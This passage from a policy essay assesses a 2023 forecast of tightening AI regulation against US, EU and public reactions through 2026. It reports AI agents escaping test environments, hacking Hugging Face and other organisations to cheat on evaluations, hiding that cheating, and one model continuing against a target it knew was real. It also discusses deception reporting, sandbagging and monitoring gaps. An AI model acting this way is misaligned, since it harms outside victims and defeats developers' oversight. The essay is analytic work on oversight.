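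New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way before becoming law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December only after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. The final version keeps a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is shorter than California's.

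Harrison Durland worried in 2023 that action would be delayed or watered down, and both happened to these bills. But SB 53 is a binding law on catastrophic risk from AI, and no American state had such a law in November 2023. By Barnett's measures, state regulation has since increased in both scope and strictness, though it is less strict than the bills legislators in either state had voted for.

### The campaign to override state laws

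According to IMD, a business school, states began to legislate on AI notably faster than they had on privacy or online safety. IMD expected the differences between state laws to create pressure for a single national standard. That pressure became a campaign for preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators cut this to five and tied it to federal money for broadband, but the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure from the budget bill. According to *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, by the legal research institute LawAI, the measure would have almost eliminated state law aimed at AI and "replaced it with nothing". LawAI found that more politicians rejected that approach afterwards, though supporters soon tried, and failed, to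 attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defence bill. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state's law by itself.

The 99–1 vote is good evidence for Barnett's view, because senators refused to leave AI without rules even though the president and the majority in both chambers were friendly to the industry. It is weaker evidence that senators cared about catastrophe, because many opponents of the measure were thinking of children's safety, musicians' rights or the powers of the states.

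### The White House changes its mind

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before releasing them, which partly confirmed the Stimson Center's guess. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated the order as a sharp turn, and it was one for Trump, who had revoked his predecessor's AI order on his first day in office.

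The voluntary scheme gives national security agencies early access to the models with the strongest hacking abilities but no authority to approve or block a release, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, a question about 2026, has a useful definition that counts only requirements imposed on private developers because of a model's general capability, such as compulsory risk assessments, safety tests or incident reports, so a request for early access does not qualify.

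Officials finished the detailed framework in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. They had not released it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not judge its quality or find out whether the tests cover deception.

Even so, the June order fits Barnett's theory better than anything else the federal government has done since 2023. This administration disliked AI regulation on principle and had little interest in the AI safety community's advice, but it moved towards testing once models could do something that plainly worried security officials. If growing capability can influence even this White House slightly, it probably does create pressure to regulate, though so far that pressure has been weak.

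### What Congress has in front of it

*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) reports that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026. Some are meant to help the industry grow. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but doubted that they would do so quickly.

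On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). In return, it would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. It would also write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

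House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it. One safety group complained that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", in the words of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft's twice-yearly audits would still be more than SB 53 requires. Whether the bill would make American rules stricter overall depends on what the auditors could do about a bad result and what Congress put in place when the three-year preemption ended.

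A group of senators has discussed a much stronger bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarised a Reuters report based on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person who knew about the talks. The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. This bill would override state laws too.

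The negotiators were unusually senior. John Thune led the Senate's Republican majority, Ted Cruz chaired the committee that would handle the bill, and Amy Klobuchar led the negotiations for the Democrats. They had not agreed on how much power the government would get or who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. Cruz had cancelled a committee session on the bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

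Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further and proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. Their bill is very weak evidence of what will pass, but it shows how far the range of respectable proposals has moved since 2023, when hardly anyone in Congress would have proposed such a ban in writing.

Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms and take control in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expected the patchwork of state laws to survive but thought the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Trump can veto any bill it passes, though. AI was rarely the main campaign issue, so the winners have no clear mandate on it. Smith also linked the result to a $2.5 trillion fall in technology shares over the following days, but share prices are a poor predictor of what Congress will pass.

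### Europe kept its rules for the largest models

The European Union's record is much closer to what Barnett predicted. Its AI Act became law in August 2024, and the duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider of such a model must document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Providers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce the risks they find, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents.

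For the first year, the Commission could not punish violations. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, run its own evaluations of a model, restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American regulator has comparable powers over frontier models.

The Act's reporting duty has weak points. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argued that the duty's scope is legally uncertain and depends on how one reads the definition of a "serious incident". A narrow reading would leave regulators unaware of events they most need to know about. LawAI recommended interpreting the duty in light of its purpose and giving companies better incentives to report voluntarily.

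In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing the law's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, it proposed August 2028. It did not propose delaying its powers over general-purpose models. So European policy was becoming stricter about the most capable models while the Commission tried to ease the burden on ordinary uses. This is close to the targeted regulation that Barnett wanted, although it probably resulted more from European companies' complaints about cost than from any theory of AI risk.

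Europe fits his causal claim poorly, however. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, and legislators agreed on its main duties for large models in December 2023. Most of the tightening since then has come from deadlines in the original text, not from officials responding in 2025 and 2026 to improvements in AI.

### No American law requires tests for deception yet

Barnett thought American requirements for uncovering deception were 60 to 90% likely before 2035, and SB 53 comes closest to such requirements. It requires developers to report when a model uses deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. A developer's published plan must also address the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight.

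California's legislators clearly took deceptive AI seriously, which supports Barnett's view that policymakers would worry about it. But a duty to report deception is useful only when somebody notices the deception. Barnett forecast rules for detecting it, and SB 53 does not require developers to use any particular test.

European rules are closer to his idea. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, asks developers to reduce the risk that a model will deceive its evaluators, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Since these companies mostly sell the same models in Europe and the United States, Americans may get some of the benefit without a US law.

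On 7 February 2026, Barnett's question on Manifold, where people bet with play money, stood at 82%, which is within his original range. Traders there also gave an 82% chance to testing requirements for frontier models by 2028 and an 83% chance to compulsory incident reporting by then, but only a 23% chance to a federal AI safety requirement in 2026.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a site that pools predictions, have been more sceptical. In June 2026 they gave a 45% chance that the United States would make independent checks for catastrophic risk compulsory for some AI systems before 2035. This is a stricter question than Barnett's because it requires accredited outside testers. They put the chance of compulsory federal safety checks before January 2029 at 35%, up from 25% in November 2025, when the forecast appeared beside Metaculus' *Will AI foundation model reporting requirements remain in place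 in the US* (2025). The rise is encouraging for Barnett, but 35% is still far below Manifold's 82% for testing requirements by 2028. Part of the gap may come from what each question counts, for instance whether a state law is enough. A high probability on a loosely worded question can mean only that traders expect some law to satisfy the wording.

Manifold traders had already been right to expect little regulation from Washington in the short run. They bet on whether the US would adopt a law or order intended to ban frontier companies from publishing models with dangerous capabilities, in a market titled *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* that resolved "no".

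### The commenters' forecasts

In 2023, one of Barnett's readers thought it less obvious than he did that the trend would continue without the AI safety community's work, and warned that it might reverse. The reader gave a 35% chance that American rules would be looser by January 2028 under a Republican president, but later struck out the forecast as badly defined.

The warning was a good one. If the forecast covers only federal rules, it is on course to come true, because no federal requirement has replaced Biden's reporting rules. If it also covers state laws, it could easily prove false, since SB 53 imposes duties that no developer had in 2023. That ambiguity was a good reason to strike the forecast out. Still, it is striking that a critic who expected trouble thought a loosening less likely than not, even under a Republican president.

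Another commenter gave a 40% chance that, by late 2025, respected safety researchers from different camps would clearly call Biden's order largely unhelpful or disappointing. The commenter feared that the order would be used as cover for speeding up AI and expected that it would not lead to better policy. At least one critic within the community later argued that the order would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, and that relying on the president had made it harder to win over Congress, but one critic is far from agreement across camps. The forecast is also hard to judge fairly, because Trump revoked the order before anyone could see what several years of reporting would have achieved. The expectation that the order would not lead to better policy has held up, since Congress never turned the order's requirements into law.

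Readers also disagreed about open models, whose weights anyone can download. One feared that governments would pass sensible rules but leave "a massive gaping hole" where the rules for open models should be. Another replied that Biden's order might lead to a ban on open frontier models, because it had called for a report on their costs and benefits. That report, published in July 2024, recommended monitoring open models rather than restricting them, and Trump's administration then encouraged them. The fear of a gap has proved more accurate than the expectation of a ban, at least in the United States.

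### A reversal or a delay

The American record since 2023 can count against Barnett or mostly in his favour, depending on what one takes his prediction to be.

If Barnett predicted that regulation would tighten steadily, he was wrong. The federal government abolished its binding rule, and almost two years later it had only a voluntary scheme that the public could not read. Governors vetoed or softened the strictest state bills. Someone who relied on that prediction in 2023 would have planned badly, expecting American developers to face much tougher federal rules by now.

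The more charitable interpretation is that politics delayed the trend toward tighter regulation without ending it. States passed laws while the federal government held back, and the Senate refused to cancel those laws. The White House returned to pre-release testing, and leading senators from both parties discussed a power to block models, which went far beyond anything in Biden's order. Barnett's forecast runs to 2035, so a delay of a few years does not refute it, and he never claimed that regulation would tighten every year.

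The delay interpretation seems somewhat more likely, mainly because pressure to regulate kept returning under a government that did not want to regulate. But much of the evidence for it consists of bills, which Congress can discuss for years without passing them. A federal law with real enforcement powers in 2027 or 2028 would strongly support the interpretation. If Congress instead replaced the state laws with a weak standard, the rules would end up looser, which would count against it.

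Delay also matters more on Barnett's terms than it might seem, because he measured society's response against what AI could do at the time. American developers face more binding safety law than in November 2023, when Biden's order was a few days old and its reporting duties had not begun. But their models have improved much more than the law has, so by Barnett's standard the American response has probably fallen further behind.

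## How governments and the public reacted to visible AI incidents

Barnett expected people to take AI more seriously once they could see its effects. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped test environments and hacked other organisations. The Next Web called OpenAI's case the first documented one of its kind. It was almost exactly the kind of warning shot that Soares and his critics had argued about four years earlier.

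### What the companies disclosed

On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) said its models were responsible and called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability internally, with some safeguards switched off. Without any human telling them to, the models attacked Hugging Face to find answers that would help them cheat on the test.

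OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, on 26 August 2026. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. In late May, one team had seen agents using the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant. OpenAI had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to this test. The company concluded that the system would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

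Anthropic started checking its own records because of OpenAI's announcement. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations, beginning in April. Anthropic and a testing partner had told the models they had no internet access but had left it open by mistake, so the models mostly assumed their targets were part of the exercise. One model continued after recognising that its target was real, while a newer one stopped. Neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached had noticed anything.

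On the same day in August, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that more AI agents had escaped their tests (Constantin 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). In September, Google said that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies during a test.

None of this shows an AI pursuing a secret long-term goal, which is what people fear most about deceptive alignment. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. Anthropic considered its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That description is fair for the models that treated their situation as a simulation, but less so for the one that kept going.

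### The companies slowed down, for a while

OpenAI paused some training of its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold in late August. It extended its monitoring to all training and testing in which models at or above a certain level use tools. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and began discussing an outside review with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

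In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing for a slower pace so that safety research could catch up. The journalist Joana Soares reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the idea.

Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that companies would treat an AI disaster as a reason to build better AI, and OpenAI's response partly matched this. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI argued that models with advanced hacking skills could help defenders find weaknesses before attackers did. But OpenAI lost time and money because of the pause, which fits much better with Hubinger and Shah's hope that a warning shot would change how AI companies behave. The weakness of the pause is that OpenAI alone decides when it ends.

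### Washington held hearings

House Democrats questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in August about AI agents escaping tests (*OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*, The Jerusalem Post). By September, OpenAI said it was itself pushing for mandatory national safety requirements (*US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, Business Standard, 2026).

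On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI". Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, said Altman had declined an invitation to testify. METR's president, Chris Painter, told senators that about 700 of some 10,000 agents had taken part in compromising Hugging Face, and that agents had spent days trying to hide their cheating.

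Hawley wanted companies to pay for any damage their agents cause. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that he and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026) noted that Hawley's call for regulation put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

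Other senators worried about China. Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if the United States did, and Gary Peters said the choice was "between a rock and a hard place". Ruben Gallego doubted that China would carry on, because he thought a government that restricts the internet so heavily was unlikely to let AI agents operate unchecked.

The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It asked the court to bar OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". By early December, Congress had passed no law in response to the incidents.

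### Brussels asked questions it could enforce

European officials were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic on 31 July, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Two days later, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

Citing Euronews, Constantin (2026) explains in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that the companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Among other things, the Office asked how developers secure their models and whether test environments can contain them. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. Officially, the Commission says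 only that it is assessing the replies.

The Act may not cover the incidents, because it exempts research and mostly regulates products on the market, and these models were still in testing. The Commission responds that a developer must manage serious risks throughout a model's life, from the start of its large training run. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The outcome matters well beyond these two companies, because a model that can break out of a test is dangerous before anyone sells it. A law that applied only once a model was sold would miss the period that most worries safety researchers.

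The AI Office is also small. At the time of a report by Pisonero Hernández, it had 140 staff, about 40 of whom worked on AI safety. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, told Joana Soares that the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the political backing, resources and expertise to use them immediately.

### Who would have known?

At the Senate hearing, Democrat Andy Kim worried that companies may never report many such incidents. The summer's events support his concern. Hugging Face detected its intruder, but the victims in Anthropic's incidents had not noticed theirs, and the public learned of those break-ins only because Anthropic looked for them and chose to publish what it found.

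This is a good argument for compulsory incident reporting, but the details matter a great deal. The European Union already requires it, and Brussels has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an earlier escape in May. California's SB 53 may not have applied, because it covers loss of control only when somebody is hurt or killed, and its duty to report deception is also narrow. Even a wider duty would not have produced a report until late July, when Anthropic noticed its first case, which dated from April.

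### A longer memory than Hobbhahn expected

Schubert's objection to Hobbhahn's scenario has held up very well. In the scenario, the media forgets a deadly incident within a week. The real incidents killed nobody, but officials on two continents were still pursuing them more than four months later.

Hobbhahn testified at the Senate hearing as the head of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. "These are our warning shots," he told the senators, adding that the next time "we may not be so lucky". When Gallego asked how long until AI systems reasoned in a form that people could not clearly follow, he answered "Minus 12 months", meaning that they already did. He recommended independent evaluation throughout a model's development.

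His scenario also has parliaments passing no major law, and so far they haven't passed one. But four months is a short time for a legislature, and the European investigations could lead to fines or restrictions without any new law.

The incidents are poor evidence for the "by default" part of Barnett's thesis. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the Hugging Face attack independently. Painter, Hobbhahn and Daniel Kokotajlo, who all testified, came from organisations devoted to AI risk. Senators would probably have held a hearing about the hack anyway, but without these witnesses they would have heard much more about password security and much less about AI that deceives its developers.

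### Attacks by people using AI

Governments also reacted to ordinary criminals' use of AI. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI tools, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) reports that Japan's privacy regulator received 830 notices of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these attacks are thought to have involved AI, though the count does not distinguish them from the rest. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world.

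Governments mostly responded with warnings and advice, which may be the right approach. The British agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not a new kind of attack, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all those it had seen. At the Senate hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos described an attempted AI-assisted attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. It failed because the utility had changed its default passwords.

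Strict rules for OpenAI and Anthropic would only partly help here, since many attackers use cheap open models. Unlike the escapes, the attacks can also convince a government that it needs better security without making it worry about whether AI systems will do what their makers intend.

### Which warnings change the law

The size of a disaster does not reliably predict how legislators respond. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska. Congress had argued for over a decade about liability for spills, partly over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. The year after the spill, it passed the Oil Pollution Act, which left the state laws in place. The Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010 killed eleven workers and released far more oil, but Congress passed no comparable safety law.

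The political scientist Thomas Birkland found in *After Disaster* (1997) that the effect of such events depends heavily on whether organised groups are ready to use them. Yudkowsky and Soares made a similar point about politicians who prepare a ban on superintelligence before a crisis. In 2026 there were many organised groups and draft bills, and OpenAI had publicly accepted responsibility. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) called for a congressional inquiry into the failures, aimed at regulation.

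However, the break-in had no sympathetic victims. Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI for its help, and few voters had reason to feel that the break-in affected them.

The incidents were also ambiguous, as Yudkowsky and Soares expected warnings about AI to be. An official could interpret them as a badly built test environment, a hacking problem or an early loss of control, and each interpretation suggests a different law. So far American legislators have mostly treated them as a hacking problem. The Hawley and Murphy bill would give companies a strong reason to contain their agents, which would also help with some of the larger danger. But liability works only if people can still sue afterwards, so it deters small disasters much better than the catastrophe Barnett's critics fear.

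### Worried, but about other things first

An October 2026 AP-NORC poll found that most adults think AI is developing too fast. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. People often tell pollsters they favour safety, but this question at least included a trade-off.

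Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. Through 2025, advances in technology, including AI, rarely drew more than about 1% of answers. One of Barnett's commenters gave a 75% chance that fewer than 10% of Americans would name AI in January 2028.

That forecast won't resolve for another thirteen months, but it looks good, and perhaps slightly too cautious. Even after the summer's disclosures, AI was rarely the main issue in the midterm campaigns. The best reason to doubt the forecast is that these numbers can change quickly. The coronavirus went from almost no mentions at the start of 2020 to 45% in April. A disaster that killed many people, or a sudden loss of jobs, could make mentions of AI rise as fast.

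If the forecast comes true, it will be only weak evidence against Barnett's view, because California passed SB 53 when hardly any voters thought AI was the country's biggest problem. But when voters give AI low priority, companies can weaken a law more easily, since few voters will punish a politician who lets them.

### Data centres and classrooms

Voters had a direct say on AI on 3 November 2026, when 41 local measures on data centres were on ballots in 10 states, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that the industry lost almost all of them. It won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

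The two largest American school districts also moved to restrict students' use of AI. New York City banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). The evidence behind such decisions is thin. A Stanford review found that only 52 of 1,686 papers on AI in education could test cause and effect. In those studies, students generally learned more when AI explained things or gave them practice than when it did their work.

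This is good evidence that people are paying attention to AI, but hardly any of it concerns the risk Barnett had in mind. A town that refuses a data centre does not make any model safer, and the developer can usually build somewhere else. Enough refusals might slow AI down by making computing power scarce, but that would be a side effect of a dispute about water and electricity, and it would slow safety research too.

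Voters imposed real restrictions on data centres over costs they could see on a utility bill, while an AI attack on another company led to hearings and proposed legislation. This gives some support to Barnett's fear that society would regulate the wrong things, although people have every right to object to a data centre next door without having any view on human extinction.

### Declarations without duties

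Governments also made promises to one another that autumn, none of which obliges anyone to do much.

On 9 November six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

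António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, went further in a speech on 23 November, calling for governments to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He has no power to make them agree.

The talks between the United States and China matter more because the two countries together could slow AI down considerably. In September they announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents. When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but did not describe any. China's account said that AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke noted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military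 decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

An incident channel could be valuable if either country ever loses control of an AI system, and it weakens the claim that the rivals cannot discuss the problem. But it falls far short of an agreement that either side could check, so senators who fear that China would ignore an American pause still have no reason to change their minds.

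### What an outside check can establish

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, gives a fair idea of what governments would learn if they required independent testing of the most capable models. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right.

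METR's reasons are much less comforting. It agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic had overlooked three break-ins by its own models, which supports that judgement.

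Outside review has some value. METR found weaknesses that the public could not have seen, and reported them even though it depends on the company for access. But it could not establish that the models were safe, and it has no power to delay a release. Even if a law required every developer to undergo such a review, regulators would still be relying on the models' limited abilities, and that reason for confidence gets weaker with every new model.
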